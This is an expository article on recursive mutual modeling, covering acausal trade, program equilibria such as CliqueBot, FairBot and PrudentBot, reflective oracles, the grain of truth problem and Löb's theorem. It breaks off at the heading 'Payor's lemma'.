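# Recursive mutual modeling: how agents that predict one another avoid an infinite regress, and how many minds their models would contain

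## Why agents that predict each other face an infinite regress

In recursive mutual modeling, or mutual modeling for short, two or more agents each choose what to do by predicting the others. It comes up in game theory, logic, and philosophical arguments about whether strangers who can never meet could still cooperate. If agents A and B predict each other, A's prediction of B has to contain B's prediction of A. That prediction has to contain another prediction of B, and so on, with nothing in the set-up to end the sequence.

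Take two civilizations, A and B, so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each has a star to spare. A can use its star for its own purposes, or for something that B would value more, and B has the same choice the other way round. (Caring about places one will never see is not so strange. People give money to strangers on other continents, and some mind about the sufferings of the long dead.) A is willing to do B the favor only if B does one in return. Since A can't ask, it builds a model of B and looks at what the model does. But B is deciding in the same way, so a faithful model of B has a model of A inside it:

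- Depth 0: A itself, deciding about its star.
- Depth 1: A's model of B, deciding about B's star.
- Depth 2: the model of A that the modeled B consults.
- Depth 3: the model of B inside that model of A.
- Depth 4: the model of A inside that model of B.

Depth (or level) counts how many models are nested inside one another, with the real agent at depth 0. The A at depth 4 faces exactly the same decision as the real A, so the list never ends. This chain of models is the regress, and B has a matching list with the letters swapped.

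The bargain A and B are trying to reach is called acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other and who each act on a prediction of the other. Ordinary trading partners have reputations to lose and can retaliate or go to court, but A and B have no such means of enforcement. Only their predictions of each other link A's favor to B's, and without those predictions A would do best to keep its star. Good predictions also make cheating unprofitable, because a partner who can foresee the deal can foresee a last-minute withdrawal from it. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to act on such a link, since A cannot cause B to do anything. Whichever side is right, the regress arises as soon as A and B try to predict each other.

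The blogger Scott Alexander has written popular versions of the idea. *The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander 2018), a half-joking essay for April Fools' Day, imagines two players in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. They strike a deal inside the simulations. The essay does not explain how either simulation could finish when the brain inside it is also consulting a simulation. *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, an older short story that Alexander reposted in 2017, describes a newly built superintelligence that simulates the older rival it thinks must exist somewhere, in order to negotiate a surrender. The simulated rival reports that it spent its own first milliseconds negotiating a surrender to something even older.

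### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study the same problem in a cleaner setting, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either gives the other 3 (cooperates) or keeps 1 (defects), and each cares only about their own total. The first number in each cell is A's payoff:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

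Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

That argument assumes that neither player can see how the other decides. Program games drop this assumption. Each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then makes the player's move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines such games formally and calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. It leaves the payoffs undefined when the programs never halt. Program games also avoid the dispute over acausal trade, at least for the people who submit the programs, because each player's choice of program causally affects what the other program does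 when it reads the code.

An obvious program to submit is one that rewards cooperation and punishes defection. It runs the opponent's code to see what the opponent does, then does the same:

```
program Copycat(opponent):
    move = run opponent(Copycat)
    return move
```

Copycat cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. When it plays another Copycat, its first line starts a run of Copycat against Copycat. The first line of that run starts another such run, and so on, so no run ever reaches its second line. On a real machine, the unfinished runs fill the memory and the program crashes, which programmers call a stack overflow.

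The loop appears only when both players simulate each other. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on program games, points out that Copycat would do well if the players moved in turn. If one player submits Copycat and the other knows this before choosing a program, the second player does best by choosing one that cooperates, which earns 3 instead of 1.

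### What exactly goes wrong

A computation that never ends is easy to confuse with two other problems, and solving one of the three does not necessarily solve the others.

An infinite series of beliefs about beliefs can arise without anyone computing it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 1988 paper by Howard in which the player Row knows that the player Column is rational, Column knows that Row knows it, "and so on". Such a series need not be a problem. If two people sit with a lit candle between them, both see the candle, each sees the other seeing it, and every further statement of this kind is true without anyone working through the list. Players who cooperate only conditionally have no such shared fact to ground their beliefs. If A will cooperate only when it expects B to, and B only when it expects A to, then A's belief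 about B's move depends on a belief about what B expects of A, which depends on a belief about what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. A faster computer would not help, because no level contains a fact that holds independently of the next.

Mutual prediction can also lead to contradiction. Suppose Contrarian, a program that does the opposite of whatever it predicts its opponent will do, meets Copycat, which does the same as it predicts its opponent will do. If Copycat cooperates, Contrarian defects, so Copycat should have defected. If Copycat defects, Contrarian cooperates, so Copycat should have cooperated. Even a device that could deliver true predictions instantly would not help here, because any definite prediction turns out false once the programs act on it.

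Without running the programs, we can ask which pairs of moves would obey both programs' rules. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, call such a pair a coherent outcome and show that an encounter can have none, one or several.

| Pair of programs | Moves that obey both rules | If the programs simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat and a program that always defects | One pair: both defect | They halt |
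| Copycat and Copycat | Two pairs: both cooperate, or both defect | They never halt |
| Copycat and Contrarian | None | They never halt |

Two Copycats and a Copycat–Contrarian pair look the same while the agents are trying to predict each other. But the Copycats have two possible answers and need only a way to settle on the good one. Copycat and Contrarian have none, so the only fix is to change what counts as an answer, for instance by allowing predictions to be probabilities. Even a single program can create this problem, as in van der Hoek and colleagues' example of a player who cooperates if and only if that same player defects.

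Two programs that analyze each other also don't always overflow. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers programs that search for proofs about each other instead of running each other. It shows that for programs of the right kind, a fairly short proof exists, even though such a proof might seem to require an infinite nesting of proofs about proofs.

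### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest way to avoid the regress is not to predict at all. This approach developed alongside an older argument, which the philosopher and game theorist Anatol Rapoport put forward in the 1960s and Howard's paper restates. In this argument, Column is very like Row and in the same position, so Column will decide whatever Row decides, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. Only the two matching outcomes are then possible, and Row prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The argument depends on the two players being sufficiently alike, and Barasz and colleagues remark that the claim that similar mental abilities are enough is controversial, to say the least.

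Between programs, though, sameness is something one can check:

```
program CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's text is identical to CliqueBot's text:
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

The definition is not circular, because a program can refer to its own complete text by a standard trick called quining. McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 each came up with this program. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the mathematical theory of computation. Barasz, LaVictoire and their coauthors later named the program CliqueBot.

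CliqueBot avoids the regress because it doesn't model anyone. It compares two finite strings and stops. Two players who both submit it get 3 each, and neither can gain by switching, because CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1. No program can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back.

CliqueBot's method of comparing texts can sustain far more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that it can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, so long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the other tried to minimize their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4.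 The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects against anything other than the agreed text, which would leave the first player with at most 1.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If someone adds a single space to one of two CliqueBots, in a place where the programming language ignores spaces, the program works as before, but the two texts no longer match. Both programs then defect, and the players get 1 each. Van der Hoek and colleagues report that Howard had already noticed this problem. In Oesterheld's version, one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs express the same idea, but they defect against each other because their texts differ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds the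 case of a program written in another language. Despite this weakness, a pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium, which is the usual test of a solution in game theory. Oesterheld concedes that the robustness it lacks is an intuitive notion that nobody has built into a formal definition of equilibrium.

The obvious fixes for CliqueBot don't help much. It could accept a list of other programs, but each of them would have to cooperate in return, so the programmers would have to anticipate one another by name. It could accept any program that behaves the same way it does, whatever the program's text, but no general method exists for deciding whether two programs behave the same, so nobody can write that test in full. Looser checks on the text are easy to write but also easy to fool. In an early tournament of such programs, around 2014, many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words,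 and the winner, as Oesterheld remembers it, contained those words and defected anyway.

This matters little to two programmers who can talk beforehand, because they can agree on a text and submit it. Civilizations A and B have never communicated, presumably share no programming language, and have no way to agree on where the spaces go. To cooperate, they have to go back to predicting what each other would do and find some way to bring that prediction to an end.

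Agents can avoid the regress in several ways. They can look for a fixed point, a set of predictions that stays true when everyone acts on it. An idealized device called a reflective oracle extends this to programs like Contrarian by allowing its answers to be random. A program can also search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, as FairBot does, and Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Another option is for a program to simulate its opponent but, with some small probability each time, act without simulating, so that the chain of simulations is certain to end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses this method. An agent can also stop at a fixed depth by assuming that the innermost player does not predict anyone. Finally, each nested model can be simpler than the one containing it, until one is too simple to contain another.

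## Finding predictions that are consistent with each other

Suppose A and B each hold a copy of the same sheet, which lists a prediction of A's choice and a prediction of B's choice. Each agent reads the prediction of the other's choice and picks its best reply. If their choices match the sheet, the predictions are correct. They are also correct at every depth, because A as modeled at depth 2 or depth 400 reads the same sheet and makes the same choice. So instead of working through the regress level by level, the agents only need predictions that are correct when everyone acts on them.

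A sheet that meets this condition is a fixed point, an input that a function returns unchanged. The function here takes a set of predictions and returns what the agents would do if they believed those predictions. It isn't obvious that such a sheet always exists, and even if it does, A and B still have to end up with the same one.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash described in 1950, is a fixed point of this kind. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, because defecting is each player's best reply to any prediction of what the other will do.

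Some games have no fixed point in definite moves. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin showing heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. This is Copycat against Contrarian with a dollar at stake. Whichever of the four pairs of moves is on the sheet, one player will make a different move.

Consistent predictions are possible if the sheet can contain probabilities. Let p be the probability that the first player shows heads and q the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails, so heads is better when q is above 1/2. The second player wants a mismatch, so heads is better for the second player when p is below 1/2. If q were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and q would be 0, contradicting the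 assumption. If q were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make q equal 1, which is also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2, and by the same argument p must be 1/2. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize their moves.

The solution is odd, though, because the first player has no reason of its own to toss a fair coin instead of showing heads every time. When q is exactly 1/2, that player wins half the time whatever it does. Only a fair toss makes the second player indifferent too. Exact ties like this one will be important later.

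In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) further object that classical game theory grants players the ability to randomize and treats them as separate from the rest of the world, although real players are physical objects like rocks or clouds. If both players in matching pennies are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code, neither can randomize, so they cannot both predict correctly. The game theorist Ken Binmore made a similar point in 1987, writing that a universal computer can predict such opponents but can't do so perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

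### An oracle for programs that consult it

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could settle. The standard example is a halting oracle, which reveals whether a given program will ever stop. A halting oracle would not let the two coin players predict each other, because both would be consulting it, and it covers ordinary programs but cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

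Fallenstein and colleagues define an oracle that can. A query to it is a pair (M, p). M is a program that eventually returns 0 or 1, and that may toss coins and consult this same oracle along the way. The number p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query asks, roughly, whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
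- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds. This small freedom is enough to deal with self-contradiction. Here is a program that asks what it will do and then does the opposite:

```
program Liar():
    answer = oracle(Liar, 1/2)
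    return 1 - answer
```

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that Liar returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is above 1/2, Liar returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0, which contradicts x being above 1/2. If x is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, which is also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. The oracle then answers at random, Liar returns 1 half the time, and both conditions hold. The oracle gives a definite and true answer about any other threshold. For example, it answers that Liar returns 1 with probability above 1/4 but not above 3/4.

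A reflective oracle must handle Liar and every other program at the same time. To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues in effect consider an infinite table that lists the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query and each program's probability of returning 1. Most such tables are inconsistent. A correction rule revises any table by setting the oracle's probabilities to fit the listed program probabilities, and the programs' probabilities to fit the listed oracle probabilities. A table that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists.

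The theorem needs a rule without gaps, so the freedom to randomize is essential. For Liar, the rule corrects x to 1 when x is below 1/2 and to 0 when x is above it. Without randomization, this rule jumps from 1 to 0 and never returns its own input. Allowing every value between 0 and 1 at x = 1/2 fills the gap and makes 1/2 a fixed point.

The proof does not produce the table, but Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to construct it for a finite set of queries that refer only to one another and consult the oracle a limited number of times. They turn each query into a player in a game, add some auxiliary players, and set the payoffs so that each query's correct answer is its player's best move. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of that game then yields the oracle's answers.

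Agents can use the oracle to choose. Say that A has two actions, 0 and 1. Scale A's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and write u(0) and u(1) for what A can expect from each action, given how B behaves. Now define a helper program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

This number is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so A submits the query (E, 1/2) and takes whichever action the oracle returns. E depends on what B does, and B chooses by making a similar query about a helper program that depends on A. The definitions are still circular, but running them doesn't cause an infinite loop, because A's whole decision is one call to the oracle and any program that runs A gets a result at once.

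In matching pennies, with heads as action 1, the first player's helper returns 1 with probability q and the second player's helper returns 1 with probability 1 − p. The two conditions then force p = q = 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built this way play a Nash equilibrium of whatever game they are in, with their randomness coming from the oracle. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

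In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads both A and B to defect. With the payoffs divided by 4, cooperating is worth 1/4 less than defecting whatever the other player does. If cooperating is action 1, the helper program returns 1 with probability 3/8, so the oracle has to answer 0. The agents avoid the regress and predict each other perfectly, but they get only 1 each. They defect because they follow causal decision theory. They count only what an action causes, and hold the other player's choice fixed while they compare actions.

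### Learning to predict an unknown opponent

Each helper program contains the other agent's code, but strangers usually have only beliefs about what the other might do, which they revise as they watch. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of this type in a game that repeats forever. Each player starts with probabilities over the strategies the others might be using, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually come as close as one likes to playing a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

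The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because the other agents are choosing best replies to their own beliefs. A class of strategies satisfies it only if the best replies to beliefs about the class also belong to the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on", along with the version that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or, from some round on, defect forever. Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, puts some best replies outside the class, so the condition no longer holds.

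Adding the missing strategies doesn't repair this, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes. If player 1's strategy is missing from player 2's beliefs, adding it changes player 2's best reply, which may then be missing from player 1's beliefs. Adding that reply changes player 1's best reply, and so on. The regress returns at the level of whole classes of strategies. A class that is itself a fixed point would stop it.

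Two results suggested that no large class of this sort could exist. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for repeated games such as matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- For every strategy in the class that randomizes, the class also contains a definite one that only ever makes moves to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
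- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

Matching pennies gives a feel for the difficulty. If a player's strategy is definite and the opponent has learned it, the opponent wins every round, so the strategy cannot have been a good reply. (Nachbar's result does not cover games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one move is best whatever the other player does.)

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered a version of matching pennies in which each payoff is shifted by a small random amount, which could be any real number in some range. A rational player randomizes only when both moves are worth exactly the same, and after the shift the chance of such a tie is zero, so rational players make definite moves. Then either they fail to learn to predict each other, or one of them can foresee the other's next move and fails to exploit it.

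Leike and colleagues nevertheless found a large class, 23 years after Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem. It consists of every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable strategies. Such a program can also compute beliefs spread over the whole class, and it can find a best reply to those beliefs by comparing actions with the same kind of query that A used above. The best replies are therefore in the class too.

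In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain how the class avoids the impossibility results. It lacks Nachbar's third property. With all programs numbered, a strategy can consult the oracle about program t in round t and make the opposite move. If program 57 is a definite strategy, this one departs from it in round 57, so no definite strategy in the class can replace it. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class includes only payoffs that a program with the oracle can compute, which rules out shifts by arbitrary real numbers. Some programs also never finish, and the oracle determines how their missing output is counted. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this gives the oracle enough influence over the players' beliefs to make two moves worth exactly the same. This does answer the theorem,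 but it means the ties hold because the oracle sets them up.

Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the later one, which corrects it. The 2016 paper said that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed immediately for its class, but it did not construct the class of strategies this requires or give a proof. It also said that the players must know that the others update by Bayes' rule, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues construct the class, along with a belief that gives weight to every strategy in it, and prove that ordinary Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are in approach a Nash equilibrium. These players never need to randomize to do as well as they can, yet in matching pennies they end up close to tossing fair coins if they care little about later rounds.

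When the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who are playing matching pennies without realizing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. Both could do better, but each is nearly certain that changing its routine would bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries it and finds out otherwise. The agents can solve this problem by exploring through a method called Thompson sampling. Each agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it currently seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents come arbitrarily close to best replies in any computable game, even one that none of them knew at the start.

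### Answers that are right in the end

The 2016 paper also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but there is no general way to know when the guesses have become good. For example, one can guess whether a program will ever halt by running it and answering "no" until it stops, then "yes". This guess is eventually right for every program, but while it is still "no", there is no general way to know whether it will change. By contrast, someone calculating the digits of π can choose a precision and know when they have reached it.

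Leike and colleagues approximate their oracle with a search. At stage k, the search fills in answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs in those queries for k steps to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it moves to stage k + 1, with one more query and finer rounding. If every continuation leads to a contradiction, it backtracks and changes earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so each answer eventually closes in on a value. Leike and colleagues also prove that no program can use a reflective oracle to decide which programs halt, because random answers at the ties leave out too much information.

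They describe the result as purely theoretical but hope it might lead to practical methods. A has to allocate a star by some date, and the search would give it a table of provisional answers without indicating which ones to trust.

### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents discussed so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole "universe", including the agent's own behavior, so the agent predicts its own next action along with everything else. Wyeth and colleagues had shown that reflective oracles allow an agent to hold consistent beliefs about its own strategy, but they kept those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the world. When one hypothesis covers both, the agent's own action can be evidence about what others will do. If many of the likely universes contain another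 agent that works the same way, then an agent that learns it is about to cooperate will think the other is more likely to cooperate too.

Meulemans and colleagues say that such agents have "infinite-order theory of mind". Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others think. At the first order, A predicts B, at the second order, A predicts what B predicts of A, and so on. These agents satisfy the grain of truth condition, which makes everyone's predictions converge on what everyone does. The predictions then agree at every order, without the agents having to work through infinitely many orders one by one.

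The agents also choose differently. They follow evidential decision theory, which favors the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, whether or not it causes the good result. So they need a different notion of equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues propose two, which differ from Nash's in what an agent expects of the others if it were to act otherwise than it does:

| Equilibrium | What an agent expects if it acted otherwise | Can two players cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma? |
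|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others carry on as before | No |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply, so long as nothing that actually happens contradicts them | Yes, if each believes that the other's move will match |
| Embedded | Whatever a rule known to all the players implies | Yes, if the rule has similar players changing together |

Both embedded equilibria allow Rapoport's argument about players who are alike. Two copies of an agent can each believe that the other's move will match its own. Both then cooperate, so the outcome does not contradict their belief.

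The agents don't have to know from the start that they are copies. In another example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns some probability to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the other's strategy was drawn independently from a large pool. With the payoffs used here, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting gains 2 if the other is a copy and loses 1 if it isn't, so it cooperates once it thinks the probability of a copy is above 1/3.

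Suppose two agents each start with a 10% probability that the other is a copy, and both defect. A copy always makes the same move, but an unrelated strategy might not, so every round in which their moves match makes a copy more likely. If only 20% of the pool of unrelated strategies would have defected in every round so far, the probability has risen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%, and both agents switch to cooperating permanently. But if 30% of the pool would defect forever against a defector, the probability never gets above about 27%, and they defect forever.

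So the outcome depends on the agents' starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability that the agents are copies. They reason that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, and that a universe with two copies of one agent takes only about half as long to describe as a universe with two different agents. This argument is reasonable for copies but weaker for two civilizations that evolved separately and may have little in common besides the problem they face.

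The embedded equilibrium has a related weakness. Whether cooperation counts as an equilibrium depends on the rule for what would happen if a player acted differently. The definition takes this rule as given, either by nature or by a designer, but causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what that rule should be.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that once agents may also be wrong about their rewards, any definite behavior, by any number of agents, is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that expects disaster from every alternative to its current behavior never tries one, so it never learns that it is wrong. Agents that don't predict themselves have the same problem.

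### Choosing among the fixed points

Fixed points define what it means for mutual predictions to be consistent, but not which consistent set will come about. For example, two Copycats could use a reflective oracle instead of running each other, with each asking whether the other cooperates with probability above 1/2 and cooperating if the answer is 1. The oracle's conditions would still allow both to cooperate or both to defect, and would also allow each to cooperate at random half the time, for an average payoff of 2. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favor mutual cooperation, whereas the logic of FairBot's proofs does.

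Even when agents learn to predict each other, more than one equilibrium may be possible. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two agents who use Thompson sampling in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may not learn to cooperate, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

A more serious problem is that all these results give every agent the same oracle. Suppose instead that Copycats cooperate under A's oracle and defect under B's. Each oracle is perfectly reflective with respect to programs that consult it. But if A and B both play Copycat, A cooperates and gets 0, while B defects and gets 4. Agents that share an oracle have, in effect, already agreed on which fixed point to play. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate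 that it might suit the parts of a single mind, or members of a common culture whose shared norms could pick out one outcome. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative oracle that supplies predictions directly, but all the agents that use it have to start from the same initial beliefs.

Two civilizations that separately run the search Leike and colleagues describe could arrive at the same oracle only if they also made the same arbitrary decisions. The search has to order all possible programs and the possible answers it tries, and different orders can lead to different oracles. A and B also couldn't learn to agree the way Kalai and Lehrer's players do, because those players watch each other's moves round after round, whereas A never sees what B did with its star.

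Choosing the best fixed point would work for the two Copycats, because one outcome is better for both than the others. But bargains often have versions that favor different sides. Suppose that A and B could make a deal worth 5 to A and 2 to B, or a deal worth 2 to A and 5 to B, and that both get nothing if they act on different deals. Each deal is a fixed point, and each agent prefers a different one. The only fixed point that treats them alike is one in which each acts on its own favorite with probability 5/7. They then act on different deals 59% of the time and average about 1.4 each, which is less than the 2 that either would get if it accepted the other's favorite deal.

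## Replacing simulation with proof

Copycat finds out what its opponent will do by running it. Sometimes a program could find this out by reasoning about the opponent's code instead, just as we can know that the square of every even number is even without squaring them all. The reasoning can be short even when the computation would never end.

### Statements about what can be proved

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. A proof needs axioms, usually those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms about the whole numbers. PA can also be used to reason about programs and proofs, because Kurt Gödel found a way to give each formula and each proof a number. The claim that a given proof of a formula is valid then becomes a statement about arithmetic.

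Logicians write □φ, read "box φ", for the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in PA. They write ⊢ φ to say that PA does in fact prove φ. The difference is that □φ is a sentence PA can use inside its own proofs, while ⊢ φ is a remark about PA from outside. Three rules connect them (the arrow means "if … then"):

- If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. Anyone who has a proof can check it, and PA can carry out the check. This rule is called necessitation.
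- ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them into a proof of ψ. This is distributivity.
- ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA can prove the first rule about itself.

It seems that PA should be able to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only says that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't. Löb's theorem states:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

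So PA can prove □φ → φ (if PA proves φ, then φ is true) only when it can prove φ itself. As Levine notes, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". If ψ has a proof, then PA proves □ψ → φ. PA also proves □ψ, by checking the proof of ψ, so it proves φ. This argument can be formalized in PA, which gives ⊢ □ψ → □φ. The theorem assumes ⊢ □φ → φ, so ⊢ □ψ → φ. Since □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, PA proves ψ. Then ⊢ □ψ, and so ⊢ φ.

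### Why two FairBots cooperate

```
program FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

When FairBot plays FairBot, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft, even though each needs a proof that the other cooperates and it looks as if neither can go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens. Without hints, they all got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

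Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof that works even if the two programs are not copies of each other. Let P be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and Q the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Line | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ (□P → Q) ∧ (□Q → P) | If there is a proof that one of them cooperates, the other cooperates. This follows from their code. |
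| 2 | ⊢ (□P ∧ □Q) → (P ∧ Q) | If there are proofs for both, both cooperate. |
| 3 | ⊢ □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q) | A proof that both cooperate provides a proof for each. |
| 4 | ⊢ □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q) | If there is a proof that both cooperate, both cooperate. |
| 5 | ⊢ P ∧ Q | Both cooperate, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4. |

Line 4 is a conditional statement that PA can confirm from the code alone. It looks circular, but it doesn't assume that anyone cooperates or that a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, PA can then prove that both FairBots cooperate. The regress never starts because neither FairBot runs the other. Each searches through a list of finite texts and eventually reaches one that contains this argument.

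Mutual defection would also have been consistent, because neither program would cooperate if no proof existed. The programs cooperate because cooperation is the only move for which FairBot needs a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the two moves swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

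Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues answer this with the same swap. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and each proof into another of the same length. The result is the same match with the players' positions exchanged and their moves reversed, so the two programs must make different moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

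### FairBot's needless generosity

FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent does. If PA proves only true statements, the opponent really does cooperate, so nobody can exploit FairBot. But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates whatever it faces. It gets 3 from this, when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues treat this as a serious flaw, and their PrudentBot corrects it with a second test:

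```
program PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

DefectBot always defects. An opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot is giving its cooperation away, so PrudentBot has no reason to pay for it. The payoffs below are for the program on the left:

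| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom for the second test. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it would not cooperate even with its own copy.

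Barasz and colleagues prove that a program that acts only on what it can prove about its opponents' moves must test its opponent against a third program if it is to cooperate mutually with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. They also found obstacles to several natural definitions of a best program of this type. A program that Duclaux and colleagues study helps show why. It defects if it can prove that its opponent is FairBot, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot gets 1 against this program and DefectBot gets 4, so no program can do well against everyone.

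### Payor's lemma

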